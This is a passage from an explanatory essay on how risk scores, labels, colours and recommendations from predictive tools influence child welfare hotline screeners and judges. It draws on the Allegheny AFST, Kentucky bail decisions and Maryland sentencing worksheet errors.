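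Professionals may need a label less than jurors do. When 60 forensic clinicians made hypothetical decisions from numerical probabilities, adding a verbal term such as "high risk" to the number had no effect. Adding "high" may also have no effect on screeners who already see a number, unless the label comes with an instruction or an approval rule, as Allegheny's labels did.

### The boundary or the word

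Categories add boundaries to a scale and attach a judgment to each range. An experiment that Peters describes tested the boundaries separately from the judgments, although it was about choosing a health plan. Participants compared six plans, with members' satisfaction shown as numbers on a scale. One group saw the scale alone, another saw it divided by lines, and a third saw the same divisions labelled poor, fair, good and excellent.

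| Display | Chose one of the two best-quality plans |
|---|---|
| Numbers on a scale | 35% |
| Numbers and dividing lines | 36% |
| Numbers, lines and evaluative words | 53% |

The lines alone made almost no difference. The words changed people's choices even though every group could see the numbers, perhaps because people learned from "poor" and "good" how to feel about a 67 or an 83. The 60 clinicians responded to added words in the opposite way, and experience may explain the difference. A forensic clinician already has some idea of what a 20% risk of violence means, but people who rarely compare health plans don't know whether 67 is a bad satisfaction score.

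On this reading, labels would influence new screeners most, because they have seen too few scores to know what a typical one looks like. Peters also lists time pressure and complex tasks among the conditions that make people rely more on feelings, and hotline screeners face both.

### What readers take "high risk" to mean

People may understand the same risk category differently. In one study, 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what verbal terms for risk meant, and their verbal ratings of one group of violent offenders changed when they compared it with another group. A screener's idea of "high" might similarly depend on whether the previous call was about a truant or a starving infant.

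Tool designers don't use "high risk" consistently either. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, points out that a developer could apply the label to every probability from 0.50 to 0.99. Under the first AFST, "high" meant a placement rate of about 9%. Someone who moved from a court to the hotline could therefore see the same label on families with less than a fifth of the risk it indicated in court.

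Standardising the cut-offs would help, but similar tools can still put the same person in different categories. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that this happens with tools for predicting sexual violence, and that even when the tools assign the same label, professionals vary widely in what they take it to mean.

*The case against categorical risk estimates* also objects that categories present a value judgment as a scientific result. Calling a risk "high" means deciding how many unnecessary interventions are worth accepting to prevent one serious harm. Hotline managers may well be entitled to make that judgment for their staff, but screeners see it only in combination with the prediction, as they do with Allegheny's mandatory label.

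Readers who see a percentage must judge for themselves whether the risk is high, and they may not know how. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, in *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, questioned 153 jurors after real hearings on whether to confine sexual offenders. Of these, 81.7% thought that a 15% chance of reoffending made an offender "likely" to reoffend. Yet *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention* reports that in focus groups on heart disease, most patients who saw only the figure of 16% thought their risk was safe because it was so far from 75% or 80%. They became concerned only after learning that 16% was a large risk for that disease.

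The girl's 13% falls just below both figures, so a screener could easily take it as alarming or reassuring. In the records used to build the first AFST, courts placed about 9% of all referred children within two years, so her risk is nearly one and a half times the average. Showing the 9% beside her 13% would give the screener a reference point without labelling her risk as high or low.

Staff preferences don't show which format is best. *The case against categorical risk estimates* says that judges and practitioners prefer categories, but in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, an interview study of a tool for assessing suicide risk, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages. They also wanted more guidance on interpreting the percentages. More than half thought the tool's percentage for the higher-risk example was too low, which could mean the tool was wrong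 or they expected a serious risk to have a larger number.

### Ranks and the meaning of a 20

The ACLU objected that a ventile doesn't show how likely a removal is, and Allegheny's figures support this. Developers tested the first placement model on 23,069 held-back records. Within two years, courts had placed 36% of the 1,717 highest-ranked children and 16% of the 5,720 ranked just below them. The higher group covered about 7% of the records, but a score of 20 covers only the top 5%, or about 1,153 records.

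The placement rate at a score of 20 was roughly between 36% and 46%, assuming that the rate doesn't fall as the rank rises. Under that assumption, it can't have been lower than the 36% for the whole group. The upper figure assumes that the 564 children in the group who ranked below the top 5% had a placement rate of only 16%, the other extreme. They would account for about 90 of the group's 618 placements, leaving 528 among the 1,153 children who scored 20.

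So between 54% and 64% of the children with the highest possible score were not placed within two years. The real share may have been higher, because Vaithianathan and colleagues later found that siblings could have been split between the records used to build the first model and those used to test it, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

A 20 has meant something different under other models:

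| Model | Children with a 20 placed within two years | Will most of them be placed? |
|---|---|---|
| First AFST model | About 36% to 46% | No |
| Larimer County's model | 48% | No, but nearly half will |
| Second AFST model | About 55% | Yes |

These rates don't allow a fair comparison of the models, because the second AFST figure covers only referrals the county had investigated, and investigated children are more likely to be placed. In the first model's data, 13% of children whose referrals the county had screened in were placed within two years, compared with 5% of those it had screened out. But a screener who sees only a 20, or hears only "top 5%", can't tell which row of the table applies.

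Comparing one rank with another can make a risk sound even larger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services matched children's highest placement scores with hospital records and reported that children with a 20 were 21 times as likely to have gone to hospital for a self-inflicted injury as children with a 1. The rates were 0.65% and 0.03%, so more than 99 in 100 children with the top score had no such visit. The rates of hospital visits for physical assault were 3.14% and 0.18%. The comparison is useful for checking whether the model identifies endangered children, but it would badly mislead a screener who read it as a particular child's risk.

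Direct tests of ranks against probabilities are hard to find. The closest is Varela and colleagues' experiment, in which some participants saw how an offender's risk compared with that of other offenders. These participants rated the low scorer only somewhat below the high scorer, so the comparison worked less well than a category and slightly better than a percentage. But it gave relative risk, not a position on a 20-point scale. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* also reports that not everyone understands percentile ranks.

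An agency could show both the rank and the probability, but the Larimer teams that Grimon and Mills studied apparently never discussed the chart of removal rates on their screen. This suggests that teams will use a probability only if it is as prominent as the rank. Printing the rates on the score bar might help. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested displays on 2,699 people online and found that labels with uneven steps improved understanding when the risks rose unevenly. Allegheny's bar has evenly spaced scores, although the probability rises much faster near the top.

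### Colour

Sutherland and colleagues at the Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, ran two randomised studies of how colours affect people's use of risk matrices. These grids show how likely a hazard is along one side and how serious it would be along the other, and organisations usually colour the cells from green to red. Some participants chose which of several risks to reduce, and some said how much they would pay to reduce them. Participants put too much value on moving a risk from one colour to another.

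Suppose a safety manager can cut the likelihood of one hazard from 30% to 21% or of another from 22% to 18%, and the colour changes from amber to green at 20%. If the two hazards would do equal harm, the first option prevents more of it, but only the second changes the colour to green. In the studies, colour pushed people towards choices like the second. Highly numerate people showed this bias most, so choosing staff who are good with numbers may not protect an agency from it.

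Proto, Recchia and colleagues, whose 2023 paper on these experiments is quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, recommend leaving colour out of a matrix when the aim is to inform people and not to persuade them. They think this matters most where the colours don't follow clear numerical cut-offs and users have no training. Colour makes more sense where it marks a level at which an organisation has decided to act. By that reasoning, red would suit the scores that trigger Allegheny's high-risk protocol better than it would suit a 16, for which the county has no rule.

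The shading on Allegheny's bar is continuous, so it has none of the colour boundaries these experiments tested. But the screener who spoke of "yellow reports" had evidently divided it into colours anyway. A smooth gradient may reduce the effect of colour boundaries without removing it, and staff could differ on where yellow begins and ends.

The evidence that colour conveys danger is weaker. People in the heart disease groups liked a thermometer display because its red made the risk feel serious. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, two of the six people who saw traffic-light colours worried that green would make others careless. These interview opinions don't show that anyone would have decided differently. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of laboratory tests, found that the effects of red are much less reliable than commonly believed. In a well-known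 group of experiments on whether seeing red harms test performance, 28 of 50 results showed no effect and seven were mixed.

The evidence therefore better supports the idea that people respond to a coloured boundary than the idea that red alone frightens them into acting. This fits the health plan experiment, in which lines had an effect only when words explained what they meant. Colour can both mark a boundary and convey its meaning. No study has isolated this effect in child welfare staff, and using a matrix to choose which hazard to reduce is a different task from screening a report to decide whether to investigate. A hotline could test for the effect by showing screeners the same scores on a grey bar and a coloured one.

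### Where to cut, and how finely

Dividing a risk scale into categories gives different labels to some similar cases on either side of a boundary, and the same label to some cases with quite different risks. By the rates on Larimer's chart, for example, a category from 15 to 20 would include both children with a 14% chance of removal and children with a 48% chance.

When the first AFST was tested on past referrals, the placement rate for "high" referrals was twice the rate for "medium" ones. A screener who knew those rates but saw only the category would think a family's risk had doubled when its score rose from 14 to 15, although the two scores mark nearly the same risk. For a screener who didn't know the rates, the apparent jump would depend on what "medium" and "high" meant to them. The jurors in Batastini and colleagues' study took "medium" to mean a much higher risk than it did.

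One advantage of coarse categories is that they hide small errors. Suppose an unreliable input is equally likely to lower a score by one point, leave it unchanged or raise it by one point. On a display of 20 numbers, the screener would see a wrong score nearly two-thirds of the time, but it would be off by only one. With four categories of five scores each, only the six scores next to a boundary could end up in the wrong category, each a third of the time. If all 20 scores were equally common, the screener would see the wrong category in 10% of cases.

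Each of those mistakes would be larger, because neighbouring categories are five points apart on average. The average error is about 0.6 points with numbers and 0.5 with categories. Categories barely reduce the total error, but they concentrate it on a few families near the boundaries. A screener can probably disregard a one-point error in a number, but cannot tell that a family shown as "high" was one point from "medium".

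Finer displays may also make decisions less consistent. *Forks Over Knives* raises this concern about percentile ranks and exact reoffending rates, because each judge has to decide what the figures mean. Screeners would likewise have to interpret a score of 14 for themselves and might treat it differently, while a label such as "medium" at least gives them the same starting point. Greater consistency only helps if the cut-offs between categories are well placed, since a badly placed one leads every screener to make the same mistake about the same families.

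Screeners seem to make their own categories out of a finer scale. Allegheny's staff grouped scores as low, middling and high, much as the mock jurors reduced four levels to two. Screeners who are shown 20 numbers therefore may not distinguish 20 levels of concern, but they can decide where the boundaries fall. A screener who sees a 14 and has just heard that there is no food in the house can reason that the family is one point short of a worrying score, which isn't possible if the screen shows only "medium".

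## Judges shown risk categories and recommendations

Allegheny introduced its risk score, mandatory label and approval rule on the same day, so researchers can't use its records to distinguish their effects. Courts offer better comparisons. Kentucky's judges were already hearing each defendant's risk category when the state began recommending what to do about it, so researchers can estimate the effect of the recommendation separately.

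A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as the 13% chance that a court will remove the five-year-old girl in the nurse's referral. A recommendation is advice about what to do. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, somebody has to decide what level of risk justifies acting. Two agencies with the same model could choose different levels and give opposite advice about the girl.

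### Kentucky's bail law

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Bail sets the conditions for leaving jail after an arrest, and judges often require money. Throughout this period, court employees called pretrial officers used the same checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being rearrested. An officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also give the risk category, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

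On 8 June 2011, a state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The recommendation was a policy choice as well as a summary of risk. Lenient bail was recommended in 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. Matching their existing practice would have meant recommending it for scores below 4 instead of below 14, with the same checklist and predictions.

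With the recommendation, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, compared with high-risk defendants. Judges already had each defendant's risk category, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them about risk. They still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it, so a recommendation can change many decisions even if people often reject it.

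### Defendants on either side of a cut-off

The 15-point rise may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, where before they could choose whether to. Albright dealt with this by looking at defendants close to the cut-offs.

In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Bo Cowgill used a regression discontinuity, looking for a jump in outcomes between people with nearly the same predicted risk. The comparison of Allegheny families just above and just below the high-risk threshold uses a similar method. Albright cites Cowgill's study as evidence that a change in risk label affects criminal proceedings.

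When a risk label and a recommendation change at the same cut-off, a jump in judges' decisions there could be due to either or both. Kentucky had two cut-offs between risk labels, and the recommendation changed at only one of them. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail just below each cut-off than just above it.

| Cut-off and period | What changes at the cut-off | Gap in lenient bail |
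|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate, before the law | Category, if the officer mentioned it | 7.9 points |
| Low/moderate, after the law | Category | 9.9 points |
| Moderate/high, before the law | Category, if mentioned, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction | 6.5 points |
| Moderate/high, after the law | Category, the share with an earlier felony conviction, and the recommendation | 12.7 points |

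The 9.9-point gap is Albright's estimate of the effect of the category alone. Defendants who scored 5 and 6 had similar risks and the same recommendation, but judges heard "low" for a 5 and "moderate" for a 6. It was reasonable for judges to treat the two groups differently, because low-risk defendants are safer on average and the judges couldn't tell that a particular defendant was one point from the cut-off. A screener who sees both "14" and "medium" has less reason to treat the cut-off as important. The Kentucky result therefore applies better to displays that hide the number, as Allegheny's notices do.

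At the higher cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law. Earlier felony convictions jumped by about the same amount in both periods, so they don't explain the growth. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so the 6.2-point effect is an increase of about 40%.

Some of that growth could have come from judges who began to hear the categories only when the law required it. Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how many had heard them before. Before the law, the gap at that cut-off was 80% of its later size (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests that judges had used the category in about 80% of cases. The 6.5-point gap at the higher cut-off then implies a category effect of at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). Up to a fifth of that effect, or 1.6 points, could be part of the 6.2-point growth. The recommendation's effect is therefore 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase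 of roughly 30% to 40%.

This range is less certain than it looks, because the data include less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier gaps imprecise, and the calculation treats the 80% as exact. Another of Albright's checks, which doesn't depend on this range, looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored 0. Any judge would have recognised them as low-risk without hearing the category, yet the share of them given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. For these defendants, the recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it gave them almost no new information about risk.

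These figures measure the combined effect of a state legislature's recommendation and the small burden of giving a reason to depart from it. A hotline manager's recommendation might have less authority. Removing a recommendation may also affect decisions. Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that US immigration authorities released detainees half as often after their risk tool stopped recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman couldn't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

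### Whether a recommendation shields judges from blame

Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendation because it made one kind of mistake less costly to them. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, the public can see the mistake. If the judge keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, judges care about the damage to their reputation and require money when

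chance of misconduct if released × cost of a visible mistake > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge loses 10 units of reputation for a visible mistake and 2 for detaining someone, and half of the defendants who must pay stay in jail. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the judge requires money from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation lets the judge blame the legislature for half of the damage, the judge loses only 5 units for a visible mistake, and the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance now goes home without paying, although the judge's opinion of the risk has not changed.

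Albright's results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They count against the idea that recommendations only inform judges about risk, but they don't rule out other explanations. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may have taken the easier option at the end of a short phone call. Albright's descriptions have also become more general. The November 2024 abstract refers to "reputational cover" and the April 2025 version to reduced liability, while the newest abstract mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

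People may also follow a recommendation because they misunderstand the rules. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight judges, describes a judge who felt more bound by a bail tool's recommendations than the training required. The judges had been told that they kept full discretion, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. Similarly, one Allegheny screener wrongly believed that a score required a recommendation to investigate.

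Elections expose judges to more public scrutiny, so they offer another way to look for an effect of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants changed little. This fits the blame explanation, but the pattern would be much the same if judges simply became harsher before an election towards defendants who seemed dangerous.

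Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they wanted to make anyway. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large criminal courts described using scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The score then affects how the judge defends the decision but may not affect the decision itself.

A recommendation can protect decision-makers from blame or expose them to it, depending on what it recommends. Kentucky's protected judges who made the decision most likely to bring criticism. Allegheny's high-risk notice exposes supervisors who want to close a case, because if they override it and turn out to be wrong, they have ignored an explicit warning. If that makes a visible mistake 20 times as bad for them as an unnecessary investigation, instead of 10 times, the level of risk at which it is safer to investigate falls from 10% to 5%. The low-risk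 notice is closer to Kentucky's recommendation, since staff who close a case can say they followed it.

### Wrong recommendations in Maryland

Kentucky's recommendations followed the law correctly, so they don't show how judges respond to incorrect ones. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied errors in the worksheets that Maryland courts use to recommend prison sentences. The figures below come from the paper's 2011 working version.

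A Maryland sentencing worksheet contains one score for the seriousness of the offence and another for the offender's history. Usually a lawyer or a probation agent looks up the two scores in a grid and copies the recommended sentencing range onto the worksheet. The guidelines are advisory, and judges don't have to explain a departure from them. Fewer than half of their sentences fall within the recommended range.

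The researchers recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 sentences given to men aged 18 to 35 between 2001 and 2004, and found that about 10% were wrong. In most of these, someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. The middle of the range was on average 17.6 months below the correct figure when the recommendation was too low, and 27.4 months above it when the recommendation was too high.

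These copying mistakes make a better experiment than Allegheny's wrong scores, which were not random, because the mistakes have much less to do with the defendant. Bushway and colleagues found few signs that errors depended on the seriousness of the case, though errors were less common for offences the court saw often. The researchers could therefore compare defendants who should have had the same recommendation but didn't.

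They estimated how many days each recommended month added to the sentence, and treated correct months separately from months that an error had added or left out:

sentence = *a* × correct months + *h* × months wrongly added − *l* × months wrongly left out + other factors

If judges ignored the worksheet or corrected every mistake, *h* and *l* would be zero. If they followed wrong recommendations as closely as right ones, both would equal *a*.

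| Type of offence | Each correct month (*a*) | Each month wrongly added (*h*) | Each month wrongly left out (*l*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 12 days longer | 6 days longer | 6 days shorter |
| Violent | 21.5 days longer | 12.6 days longer | 21.7 days shorter |
| Property | 13 days longer | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

In drug cases, about half of the guidelines' apparent influence was real. The other half arose because judges and the guidelines' designers tended to agree on which crimes deserve longer sentences. Measuring hotline screeners' deference by how often they agree with the score would overstate it in the same way, since Allegheny's screeners were making decisions that largely matched what the AFST would have scored before the tool was introduced.

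The 6 days are an average, so they don't show whether judges gave every wrong recommendation half its usual weight or missed half of the errors and corrected the rest. In either case, many judges were influenced by a wrong recommendation when they could have found the right range by looking up the two scores on the same worksheet in the grid. The correct information was harder to find at Allegheny's hotline, because a screener had to open the family's files.

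In violent cases, judges responded more strongly to recommendations that were mistakenly low than to ones that were mistakenly high. According to the estimates in the table, a recommendation 12 months too high lengthened the sentence by about five months, while one 12 months too low shortened it by almost nine. Judges thus gave months wrongly left out of a recommendation as much weight as correct months, but gave less weight to months wrongly added. Bushway and colleagues suggest that people in the courts are reluctant to follow a recommendation that seems too harsh.

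The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that errors matter. The difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at violent cases settled by plea bargain, and plea bargains settled around 70% of all cases in the study. It also did not appear in drug cases. Judges seemed to become more responsive to recommendations that were too low as the number of missing months grew, so the size of an error did little to limit its influence.

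The most encouraging result is that judges resisted these errors in property cases. Bushway and colleagues think they did so because they had handled many property crimes in lower courts and already knew the typical sentence. Seniority did not protect judges in the laboratory anchoring studies, but familiarity with a particular kind of case may help more than general experience. However, when the researchers tested directly whether errors had less effect on common offences, the estimates were too imprecise to confirm it.

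The researchers also considered whether lawyers might have agreed on a sentence first and then filled in the worksheet to match, which would make the errors look influential. To check their method, they labelled some correct worksheets as wrong and ran the analysis again. Judges gave these invented errors about as much weight as the rest of the recommendation, unlike the real errors. This makes it less likely that the real errors were part of a bargain.

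Later decisions reduced the harm from errors in the recommendation. Parole boards, which also have the worksheet, decide when many prisoners leave. In drug cases, a month wrongly added to the recommendation led to only about three more days in prison, and the errors had no further effect on time in prison once the researchers accounted for the sentence. At a hotline, an investigator can similarly limit the harm from an inflated score by closing the case after a visit, but no investigator visits the family if the hotline closes the referral.

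### Effects that faded

Judges' responses to risk tools have often been small or temporary. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge overruled the lenient default about two-thirds of the time. Releases rose by 4 percentage points, while full compliance could have raised them by 37. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without money bail rose by 13 points in the months after Kentucky made the assessments mandatory, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. Albright's data end in 2013, so her estimates describe the law's first two years.

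Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found an even shorter effect in a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, and release without a financial bond rose by 6.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. The policy changed whether judges used a score at all, so the study doesn't compare a number with a category or a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, likewise found little overall effect in a randomised trial that gave judges a pretrial assessment in only some cases.

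Letting judges override a tool has not always made decisions fairer. Albright's presentation of the Kentucky research reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites Cowgill's study and an earlier Kentucky paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), among others, as evidence that judges often override tools in punitive and racially biased ways. In Allegheny, however, departures from the score made screening rates more equal by race, so overrides can narrow or widen a racial gap depending on the setting.

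### How far the results apply to screeners

In Maryland sentencing, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are both supposed to agree to the final worksheet, so two people with opposite interests have a chance to catch an error. This check was imperfect. One public defender told Bushway and colleagues that he often struggled to read his copy, the last of six carbon-style sheets. At a hotline, nobody represents the family, so no one has a reason to challenge a number that is too high. A screener may therefore be more vulnerable than a judge to such an error.

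Kentucky's bail calls are much closer to hotline work. Judges and screeners both must forecast what someone they haven't met will do, and both have more to fear from a visible mistake than from an unnecessary intervention. But the Kentucky judge heard about the defendant from one officer over the phone and decided in minutes, while an Allegheny screener has longer and can search the records. Judges are also named in public and may have to face voters, whereas screeners mostly answer to supervisors and managers unless a child is seriously hurt.

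The finding most likely to carry over is that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about risk. It applies most directly to Allegheny's low-risk notice, which, like Kentucky's recommendation, favours the option that staff fear getting wrong and is easy to override. The notice could therefore lead screeners to close more cases than a low number would. The high-risk notice may have a stronger effect than Kentucky's recommendation, because it favours the option that already feels safer and overriding it takes more work. This prediction follows from the blame explanation, and no court study tests it.

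Maryland's main result probably applies to hotline screeners too. A wrong recommendation can influence trained professionals even when they could discover the mistake, though the effect is likely to be smaller for familiar kinds of cases. The nurse's report of hunger and dirty clothes describes a common kind of neglect, so a screener might rely less on the score for it than for a report of something rare.

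The judges' greater willingness to follow errors that understated risk in violent cases is unlikely to carry over to hotline screeners. If the judges were reluctant to punish too harshly, screeners face the opposite pressure. Allegheny's screeners also corrected inflated scores less than scores that were too low.
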